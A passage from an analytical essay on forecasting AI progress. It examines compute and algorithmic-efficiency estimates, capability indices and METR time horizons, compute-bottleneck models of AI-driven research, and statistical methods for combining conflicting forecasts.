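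An error in k can distort the estimate even more. With compute growing fourfold, a k of 0.20 gives algorithmic progress of 3.9-fold a year, and a k of 0.12 gives 24-fold. Those are roughly the lowest and highest values from the three LLaMA families.

Uncounted compute also shows up as algorithmic progress. When a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, researchers usually count only the small model's training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. The method was an advance, but DistilBERT couldn't have existed without the compute used to train BERT.

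Undercounting compute inflates the estimate of algorithmic progress only if the uncounted share grows, because a constant share leaves the growth rate unchanged. Suppose researchers counted 90% of the relevant compute at the start of a two-year period but only 50% at the end, and that the uncounted compute was just as useful. If they measured fourfold growth a year, actual growth would be about 5.4-fold, and the estimate of algorithmic progress should fall from 6.6-fold to 4.9-fold. Developers now use far more AI-generated training data than they did a few years ago, so an overestimate is likely.

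The comparison of equally capable models has the same problem in a simpler form. It measures algorithmic progress by the fall in training compute, so underestimating a later model's compute inflates the measured progress. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem because the researchers knew exactly how much compute their training runs used. That is a good reason to give their estimate more weight than its small scale might suggest, particularly when weighing it against several others that all rely on Epoch AI's compute data.

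### Faults in the capability measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary zero and arbitrary units. Adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would not change any predicted score. In the 2025 paper behind the index, Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one.

Epoch AI applies the same method to data that it keeps updating. Each time someone adds results and refits the equation, every score can change, even for models released years ago. A changed score doesn't necessarily reflect new information about that model. Forecasters should take all their scores from the same edition and re-estimate their weights when they switch editions, as they would with the relative El Niño index.

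The overall trend is fairly stable. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, or about 20% either side of the middle. The newest and hardest benchmarks are less reliable. Few models have scored well on them, so there is little evidence of how hard they are, and the equation probably overestimates their difficulty.

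A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark for identifying places from images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects which company appears to be ahead. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

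Developers may also train their models to score highly on well-known tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks for which leading companies publish results with others. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance. The comparison can't detect a bias that affects both groups, such as models improving faster on tests in general than at useful work.

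The index is less reliable for detecting a change of pace. In Ho and colleagues' tests on simulated data, their method could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a forecaster's probability of an acceleration from 10% to about 23%. In the real data, the method found that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024, just short of the doubling needed to count as a detection.

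METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, but it becomes less certain once a model completes most of the longest tasks in the test. Suppose those tasks take people ten hours and a model completes 80% of them. Its 50% time horizon must be longer than ten hours, but evaluators can only estimate how much longer by extending the fitted curve. If the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, they fall from 4 to 1 at ten hours to even at 40 hours, so the horizon is 40 hours. If the odds fall to a quarter with each doubling, the horizon is only 20 hours.

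Chance makes this worse, because long tasks are expensive to create and time, so tests have few of them. Suppose a test has five ten-hour tasks. A model that completes four has odds of success of 4 to 1, and a model that completes three has odds of 1.5 to 1. If the odds halve each time task length doubles, that one task changes the estimated horizon from 15 hours to 40. The actual calculation also uses shorter tasks, which reduces the effect but can't remove it. Time horizons are therefore least reliable for the strongest models. Faisal's figure of about a working week for the best models in 2026 is reliable only if the test has enough tasks of that length.

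The human times are estimates too. If evaluators overestimated all of them by 25%, every model's horizon would be 25% too long, but the growth rate would still be correct. If they overestimated only the times for the longest tasks, recent models' horizons would be inflated more than earlier ones', and progress would seem faster than it was. A revision that replaces or re-times the long tasks can therefore change the estimated growth rate as well as individual models' horizons.

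The capability index predicts the time horizon better than most single benchmarks do. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the horizon's logarithm, while the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data to check is 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, predicted the horizon worse than guessing the average would, even though the horizon is based on software tasks. Because the horizon grows exponentially with the index, an error of only 0.1 capability units, about two months of progress, changes the predicted horizon by 45%.

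### Comparing the indicators

The lags and incentives in this table are judgements based on how each indicator works:

| Indicator | Lag | Main source of error | Data shared with | Incentive to misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Months | Doesn't show what companies use the chips for | Spending and power figures | Moderate, since sellers benefit from apparent demand |
| Company spending | Up to a few months, often before the compute is in use | Prices change | Chip supply | Low in audited accounts, higher in announced plans |
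| Data-centre power | Often known before the site opens | Gives only an upper limit | Chip supply | Moderate, since announced sites may open late or never |
| Training-run estimates | Weeks after release, or never | Undisclosed figures and uncounted compute | Developers' own statements | High, since secrecy protects a company's methods |
| Algorithmic progress from past models | Months to years | Errors in compute and in k | Training-run estimates and benchmark scores | Low for researchers, but they depend on companies' figures |
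| Algorithmic progress from experiments | Years | Extrapolation from small models | Very little | Low |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Weeks | Choice of benchmarks and repeated fitting | Public benchmark scores | High, since developers can train for known tests |
| METR's time horizon | Weeks to months | Too few long tasks | Mostly its own tasks | Moderate, since a long horizon is good publicity |

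## When compute slows and algorithms keep improving

A slowdown in training compute could cut the pace of AI progress by about a quarter, by half or not at all, depending on how algorithmic progress responds. Developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use the same chips as training. If a shortage of experiments limits researchers most, slower compute growth will slow algorithmic progress too. If ideas and labour matter more, algorithms could keep improving at the same pace, or faster if AI systems take over some of the research.

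### Three outcomes of one slowdown

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, in line with the trends that Genewein and colleagues describe. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. In natural logarithms, the two rates add: ln 4 is 1.39, ln 3 is 1.10, and the total is 2.48. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, its logarithm halves to 0.69. The total then depends on what algorithms do:

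| Algorithmic progress | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Share of old log growth | Time for one year's progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | 6× | 12× | 100% | 1 year |
| Is unaffected | 3× | 6× | 72% | 1.4 years |
| Slows in proportion | 1.7× | 3.5× | 50% | 2 years |

Total growth depends more here on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute than on how fast algorithms were improving before. If algorithmic progress doesn't slow, total growth is between 67% and 81% of its old rate for any starting rate of algorithmic progress from 2.1-fold to tenfold a year. If it slows in proportion to compute, total growth falls to 50% of its old rate, whatever the starting rate was.

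### A model in which algorithms depend on compute

The argument for 50% comes from the model that Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025. It assumes that the time horizon H depends only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute C:

H = F(A × C).

F can be any smooth function. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%, then

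growth of H = γ × (gC + gA),

where gC and gA are again the yearly log growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

For algorithms, the model uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

yearly improvement in A = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

E is the compute used for experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

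gA = constant × E^λ / A^β.

This rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so that λ × gE = β × gA. Therefore

gA = (λ/β) × gE.

A company needs ever more experimental compute to keep algorithms improving at the same pace. If that compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, λ/β is ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.79.

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research and development (R&D) compute. Both then grow at the same rate g, and

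growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Halving g therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

This result describes the long run, and algorithmic progress takes time to slow down. Suppose λ is 1, so that doubling the experiments doubles the improvement they produce. When compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year, algorithms at first keep improving threefold a year, so total growth is 72% of its old rate. It falls to 57% after one year and 53% after two. In the first few months, a forecaster could not tell this model from one in which algorithms don't depend on compute.

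### The test on Llama and Qwen

The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model implies that γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Algorithms stay nearly fixed within a family, so if γ is constant, a log-log plot of the horizon against compute should be a straight line with the same slope in both families.

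The fit used 30 data points, most of them horizons inferred from other benchmarks. After allowing for differences in level between model families and benchmarks, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The line flattened a little for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with too little text for its size. Adjusting the compute figures for this raised the share explained to 94.9%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

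The fit supports the link between effective compute and the horizon, though two families are a small sample. The test deliberately held algorithms fixed, so the model's most disputed equation, in which algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, is still untested.

The slope also gives an estimate of past algorithmic progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months has a log growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing that by the slope, 0.454, gives 2.62 for effective compute, and subtracting 1.39 for compute leaves 1.23 for algorithms, or about 3.4-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues got 3.5-fold using their own compute data. Their figure includes gains from later stages of training, which Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of text prediction left out. Its 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so its closeness to the 2024 estimate of 2.8-fold is only weak evidence that the two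 agree.

### What the model projects

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep rising at the past rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, four years later than on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

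A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that the old trend would have reached a year later takes two years, a delay of one year. A milestone that was five years away takes ten, a delay of five.

AI systems have reached one of the model's milestones early. The old trend gives a one-week horizon in about 2028, and the model delays it by two years, to 2030. Yet according to Faisal's 2026 article, the best AI systems can already complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This early result doesn't refute the link between compute and progress, since the slowdown was not due until 2028 and the old trend was also too slow. But both projections for the one-month horizon now look too late. The model can explain the faster progress only if compute growth also sped up, but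 METR's study of Anthropic attributed most of that company's acceleration to the use of AI in research.

### Weak points in the model

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out labour is contestable. The omission rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind their successors without needing more chips. As a check, they added human researchers to the equation and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

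That result depends on how fast research labour grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold growth in staff at leading AI companies. With that growth, and with compute initially growing fourfold, the same formula gives a cut of about 36%. Research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to cancel the slowdown completely. No company could hire people that fast for long, so the extra labour would have to come from AI.

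The assumption that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate is also doubtful. An appendix to the paper shows that the simplified equation would hold without this assumption if training and experiments had roughly equal shares of R&D compute, but elsewhere the paper puts training's share at only a tenth. If the two grow at different rates, a forecaster needs to track them separately.

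The Llama and Qwen data flatten as compute increases. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a straight line, R² rose to 0.972 and the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. If returns to compute do diminish in this way, the paper's main projections understate the delay.

Later reports put OpenAI's planned spending above the figures used in the model. Higher spending brings the projected dates forward by an amount that depends on when the extra money is spent. If OpenAI had twice as much compute as planned in every year from 2027, the growth rate after 2027 would be unchanged. The model would give a horizon about twice as long in each of those years, which is worth seven months of progress at the old pace or 14 months at half that pace. To remove the slowdown, spending would have to keep growing faster than planned in later years.

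### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that abundant AI labour could largely make up for a shortage of compute. AIs doing the research could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments at a given capability level on the same chips.

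Davidson discusses a standard economic formula:

pace of progress = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. If ρ is negative, compute eventually limits the pace to a ceiling that even unlimited labour can't raise. Estimates from other industries put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. A value of −0.4, typical of US manufacturing, gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace, while −0.2 gives 32 times.

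He thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The industrial estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. His estimate rests largely on conversations with AI researchers and on his view that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

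Making up for a slowdown takes far less than that. For algorithms to go from improving threefold a year to sixfold, the pace of progress has to rise only 1.6-fold. Under Davidson's formula with a ρ of −0.4, that takes about three times as much research labour with compute held fixed. A company could therefore make up for slower compute growth for a while, even if a bottleneck ruled out an explosion. Sustaining this would be harder, because labour would have to keep growing as ideas became harder to find.

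Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much a company shifts from one input to another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements that work best together.

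The main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, because companies shifted strongly towards compute as it became cheaper relative to wages. But larger models may need larger experiments. Counting experiments close in size to the leading training runs, instead of raw compute, gave an estimate of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

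The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the researchers assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was nine times its training compute. A constant error in the ratio would do little harm, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both results.

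Davidson has a good objection to the second version. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that developers could run has fallen over the past decade. Algorithmic progress didn't slow, as it should have if those experiments were the main limit.

A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe is less encouraging for AI labour. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Later AI systems may do better.

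Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They think software alone probably couldn't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could replace human researchers but leaves limits on training and experimental compute to future work.

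### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to research is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up with no growth in compute or staff. This happens if

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of algorithmic efficiency

is greater than 1. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. Capability rises by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each unit of log effective compute. Each extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

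One estimate of the actual productivity gain is about 9% per ECI point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude's ECI score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the gain from AI was close to zero. Fourfold growth over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. If their productivity only doubled, the gain would be 4.4% per point.

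The conclusion that feedback is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable but sensitive to its assumptions. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9, which would lower the threshold to between 13% and 8%. With a return of 1.9, a 9% gain would be enough. Averaging the gain over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the recent gain would be 19% per point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

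Feedback that isn't self-sustaining can still make up for part of a compute slowdown. However, AI systems that do research also need compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If total compute grows more slowly, those systems compete more directly with experiments and training for it. Slower growth in training compute also slows improvement in the AI systems that do research.

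Better algorithms may also need more compute before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, C) × C.

Here algorithmic efficiency helps only until it equals training compute. Beyond that point, capability depends only on C², so halving the log growth of compute halves the growth of capability. This is the same 50% as in the Whitfill model, but for a different reason. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to build large models. If compute became scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a smaller scale.

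### GPT-5 and the shift to post-training

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how compute can appear to slow when only part of it has slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before. Had GPT-5 followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text.

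OpenAI's spending on all R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If each dollar also bought 1.5 times as many operations, total R&D compute grew about 2.7-fold. GPT-5 fits the simplified Whitfill equation, which uses total R&D compute. It also fits the view that algorithms improve independently of compute, because growth in the compute available for experiments never slowed. A forecaster who tracked only final training runs would miss this growth and might conclude that better algorithms had fully made up for less compute.

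Much of the gain came from post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. Epoch AI illustrates this with approximate costs. GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With newer reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance with $20 million of pre-training, reducing the total cost by a factor of about nine.

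Counting post-training compute barely changes the size of GPT-5's training run in this example, but it changes what a forecaster should expect next. Developers had been spending so little on post-training that they could increase it greatly at low cost. Tripling it from $2 million would raise GPT-4.5's total by only 2%. Once post-training costs as much as pre-training, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. A forecaster who treated the ninefold saving as a yearly trend would be extrapolating a gain that soon becomes much more expensive to repeat.

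The same shift affected other companies. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. That is less than 1.6-fold growth a year, slower than the twofold growth in the table above, yet capability progress sped up in 2024. For effective compute to have kept growing 12-fold a year, algorithms, including post-training methods, would have had to improve almost eightfold a year. This is good evidence that progress can continue when final training runs stop growing quickly, but much weaker evidence about a slowdown in all compute, because companies were still adding chips for experiments.

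Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 is now out, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction because there is so little data on recent models' training compute.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that better evidence requires deliberate tests. For example, a company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from extra researchers without extra compute, their answers would favour the 50% outcome. If they expected nearly as much from doubling researchers alone as from doubling both, algorithms could probably keep improving through a compute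 slowdown.

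## Combining forecasts built on different models of progress

When forecasts built on different models disagree by more than their stated errors, the combined forecast should usually have a wider range than any of them. A gap that large suggests that at least one model is wrong, and a model's stated error rarely accounts for that possibility. A second measurement of the same quantity, by contrast, normally narrows the range.

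### Two dates four years apart

In section one, the old trend predicted that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2029, and the compute-driven model predicted 2033. For illustration, we can assume each forecast has a standard deviation of two years.

A forecaster who treats the dates as independent measurements gives them equal precision weights. The combined date is 2031, with a standard deviation of 2/√2, or 1.4 years. A forecaster who instead gives each model a 50% chance of being right gets an equal mixture. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, use the standard formula for its variance:

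variance of the mixture = average variance + disagreement.

Disagreement is the weighted average of the squared distances between the individual dates and the combined date. Both dates are two years from 2031, so the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2 years.

Both forecasters give the same central date, but the first gives a 0.2% chance that the capability arrives before 2027, and the second gives an 8% chance. Someone preparing for an early arrival would ignore the first figure and probably act on the second.

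The weights affect the width of the combined forecast less than its centre. If the forecaster gives the 2029 model 80% instead of 50%, the central date moves to 2029.8 and the standard deviation falls only to 2.6 years. Allowing for the chance that both models are wrong can matter more. Suppose the forecaster weights the two models equally but reserves 10% for that chance, with a central date of 2045 and a standard deviation of ten years. The probability of arrival after 2035 then doubles, from 8% to 16%.

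### How physicists handle conflicting measurements

Metrologists, who study measurement, have a simple rule for results that conflict. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of subatomic particles, calculates

scale factor = √(χ² / (n − 1)).

Here n is the number of measurements. To get χ², the group divides each measurement's squared distance from the weighted average by that measurement's variance and adds the results. If the laboratories have judged their errors correctly, the factor should be close to 1. If it is larger than 1, the group generally multiplies the error of the average by it.

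In the example, χ² is 1 + 1 = 2, so the scale factor is 1.4 and the combined error rises from 1.4 years to 2.0. With two equally precise measurements, the inflated error is always half the gap between them, however small the stated errors are. Measurements of the gravitational constant conflict much more, and in 2018 the committee that recommends values for physical constants multiplied the errors of 16 measurements by 3.9.

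The rule assumes that every laboratory understated its error by the same factor. The mixture allows for one model being about right and the other badly wrong. The two approaches give similar uncertainties when the forecast dates are far apart. For dates ten years apart, the inflated error is 5.0 years and the mixture's standard deviation is 5.4 years.

If the two forecasts' errors are independent, a four-year gap between their dates is only mild evidence of a problem. The difference would have a standard deviation of 2.8 years, and chance alone would produce a gap of four years or more about one time in six. But forecasts based on the same data should agree more closely. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.0 years, and a gap that large should occur only about one time in 20. Disagreement between AI forecasts that rely on the same evidence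 is a stronger reason to doubt their stated errors than equal disagreement between independent forecasts.

### Why an average of good forecasts is underconfident

A combined forecast can also be too wide. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that a weighted average of different calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The average, or linear pool, is underconfident, meaning that its probabilities are too far from 0 and 1.

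Averaging forecasts can give a probability that is too cautious because it doesn't combine the forecasters' evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example. A basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a separate flip of it. A forecaster who sees heads correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If both see heads, their average is still 2/3, but the correct probability given both flips is 4/5. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, their forecasts are 2/3 and 0, which average to 1/3, although the coin can't be two-headed.

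Knüppel and Krüger calculated the size of the effect for forecasts of quantities. If the individual forecasts state their variances correctly on average, the linear pool's variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement. For two forecasts whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of two years, the expected disagreement is 2. The pool's variance is then 4 + 2 = 6 on average, but the combined date's mean squared error is only 4 − 2 = 2, so the forecaster reports a typical error of about 2.4 years instead of about 1.4.

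They propose a centred linear pool, which moves every distribution to the combined central date before averaging. This removes the disagreement term, so the standard deviation in the 2029 and 2033 example is 2.0 years. The centred pool did better than the ordinary linear pool in their simulations and on inflation forecasts.

Their result depends on the stated errors being right. Knüppel and Krüger note that extra width can be desirable when those errors are too small, which is probably the case in AI forecasting. Two forecasters with true errors of two years could typically be four years apart only if their errors had a correlation of −1, so that one was always exactly as early as the other was late. Forecasters who study the same trends are much more likely to be early or late together. If four-year gaps are common, stated errors of two years are almost certainly too small.

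A forecaster with enough past outcomes can correct the pool directly. Ranjan and Gneiting pass the averaged probability through an adjustable curve, the beta transformation, which they fit to past outcomes. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method to whole distributions and shows that it can correct errors in spread that the ordinary linear pool can't.

### Logarithmic pools

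A logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasts instead of adding them. The forecaster raises each probability density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as averaging the log-odds. The equal-weight logarithmic pool of the 2029 and 2033 forecasts has a central date of 2031 and a standard deviation of 2.0 years.

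The weights in a logarithmic pool usually add to one, so a second copy of a forecast changes nothing. That makes sense when the forecasters share all their information. If each forecast gets a weight of one instead, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 years, as it would for independent measurements. The total weight therefore represents how much separate evidence the forecasts contain.

A very low probability in one forecast has a large effect on a logarithmic pool. If one model gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 1%, the linear pool gives about 26% and the logarithmic pool gives 9%. If the second model gave 0%, the logarithmic pool would also give 0%. This is a serious drawback for AI forecasts, since a model often gives an outcome almost no chance only because it leaves out the cause. For example, a model without AI labour can't produce a software-only acceleration, and a logarithmic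 pool would treat that omission as strong evidence against one.

Krüger links the choice of pool to how forecasts are scored. Under a family of scores that includes squared error, the linear pool is the combination closest on average to the individual forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises forecasts that gave the actual outcome a tiny probability, the closest combination is usually the logarithmic pool. He also examines quantile averaging, which averages the dates at which each forecast reaches a given probability, such as 10% or 90%. It tends to give narrower ranges than the linear pool and is less underconfident, though it isn't fully calibrated either.

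### Extremizing

Extremizing moves an average probability closer to 0 or 1 to make up for the evidence that averaging fails to add together. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, use a method with one adjustable number:

combined log-odds = a × average log-odds.

If a is 1, the result is an ordinary logarithmic pool. In the coin example with two separate flips, a should be 2, which turns 2/3 into 4/5. If both forecasters watched the same flip, a should be 1. Each forecaster says 2/3 in both cases, so nobody can choose the right value of a from the forecasts alone.

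The method did better than several widely used alternatives at combining forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 experts. In related work, Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, corrected each person's probabilities and then averaged the log-odds. This improved the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) by 26.7% over simple averaging. Both methods need past questions with known answers to set the adjustment.

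*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of a team working closely together needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot. It applies the same idea to quantities. Suppose two forecasters both started from 2035, and separate evidence moved one to 2033 and the other to 2029. If the effects of that evidence add up, the shifts of two and six years give a combined date of 2027, earlier than either forecast.

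The starting point matters for probabilities too. Suppose two forecasters, using separate evidence, each give a 30% chance to an event with a base rate of 10%. Adding their evidence to the base rate gives 62%. The formula above with a set to 2 gives 16%, because it moves probabilities away from 50% rather than away from the base rate. Many AI questions concern events that would be unusual in any one year, so this error could easily lower a forecast that the evidence should raise.

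The table compares the methods for the 2029 and 2033 forecasts:

| Method | Combined date | Standard deviation | Chance before 2027 | Assumption about information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurements | 2031 | 1.4 years | 0.2% | The forecasts have separate errors, and both models are sound |
| Logarithmic pool | 2031 | 2.0 years | 2.3% | The forecasts mostly share their information |
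| Linear pool | 2031 | 2.8 years | 8% | One model is right, and nobody knows which |
| Extremizing | 2027, if both started from 2035 | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence | Each forecaster has evidence that the other lacks |

A linear pool is usually the best way to combine forecasts from models that make different assumptions about AI progress. Extremizing the combined forecast is hard to justify, since most AI forecasters study the same benchmark results and compute estimates.

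### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy is an early example of a weighted mixture in AI forecasting. She asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an economic effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She used six reference points, or anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
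| Computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short training tasks | 20% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium training tasks | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long training tasks | 15% |
| Neural network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. The human-lifetime calculation starts from about 10^24 FLOP and the evolutionary one from about 10^41, so the forecast depends heavily on the weights. Cotra combined the resulting distribution with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to get a probability for each year, with a median around 2050.

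The anchors are competing answers to one question, so a mixture is the right way to combine them. They don't have to be independent for that, but most use the same estimate of the brain's computing speed, and all use the same spending forecast. An error in that forecast would shift all six dates.

Cotra set the weights by judgement, and nobody has been able to score them. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing speed vary by orders of magnitude, and that no one has systematically replicated Cotra's model or tested it under assumptions chosen to challenge it. They also cite a critic who argued that people who start with different beliefs about the brain might reasonably be unpersuaded by its results.

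Epoch AI's 2023 review of timelines weighted whole forecasts, separating those based on explicit models, including Cotra's, from those based on judgement. The weights reflected how much Epoch AI's staff trusted each forecast, and these opinions had no track record of accuracy. The two groups were also not fully independent, because many judgement-based forecasters had probably read Cotra's report.

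### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. For its supporting forecast, Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch used two models to estimate when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One extended METR's time-horizon trend until AI could do the work of a top programmer. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering, and added time for the differences between that test and real work. The forecasters then used their own judgement to choose overall dates.

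Using two models is better than using one, but these two were far from independent. Both relied on METR's tests and assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. If that assumption was wrong, both forecast dates would be too early.

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized a version of the time-horizon model in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings take only 6/0.1 = 60 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within five years. The starting horizon therefore has little influence on the forecast. Ten doublings take 39 months and sixteen take 49, so starting from a horizon 64 times shorter delays the result by only ten months. With steady six-month doublings, the delay would be three years.

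The critique also showed that the code for the second model didn't use the curve the forecasters had fitted to RE-Bench scores. The *AI 2027* team accepted some of the criticisms but defended the assumption that progress would speed up. The episode shows how useful a close outside check can be when there are no outcomes to score forecasts against. It also weakens the case for treating the two original models as reliable but different accounts, since the doubtful acceleration affected both.

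The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released a new model in December 2025 that still relied on METR's time horizon to estimate when AI could automate programming. In a mixture, the new model should therefore replace the old ones and not count as an additional source.

### Panels and surveys

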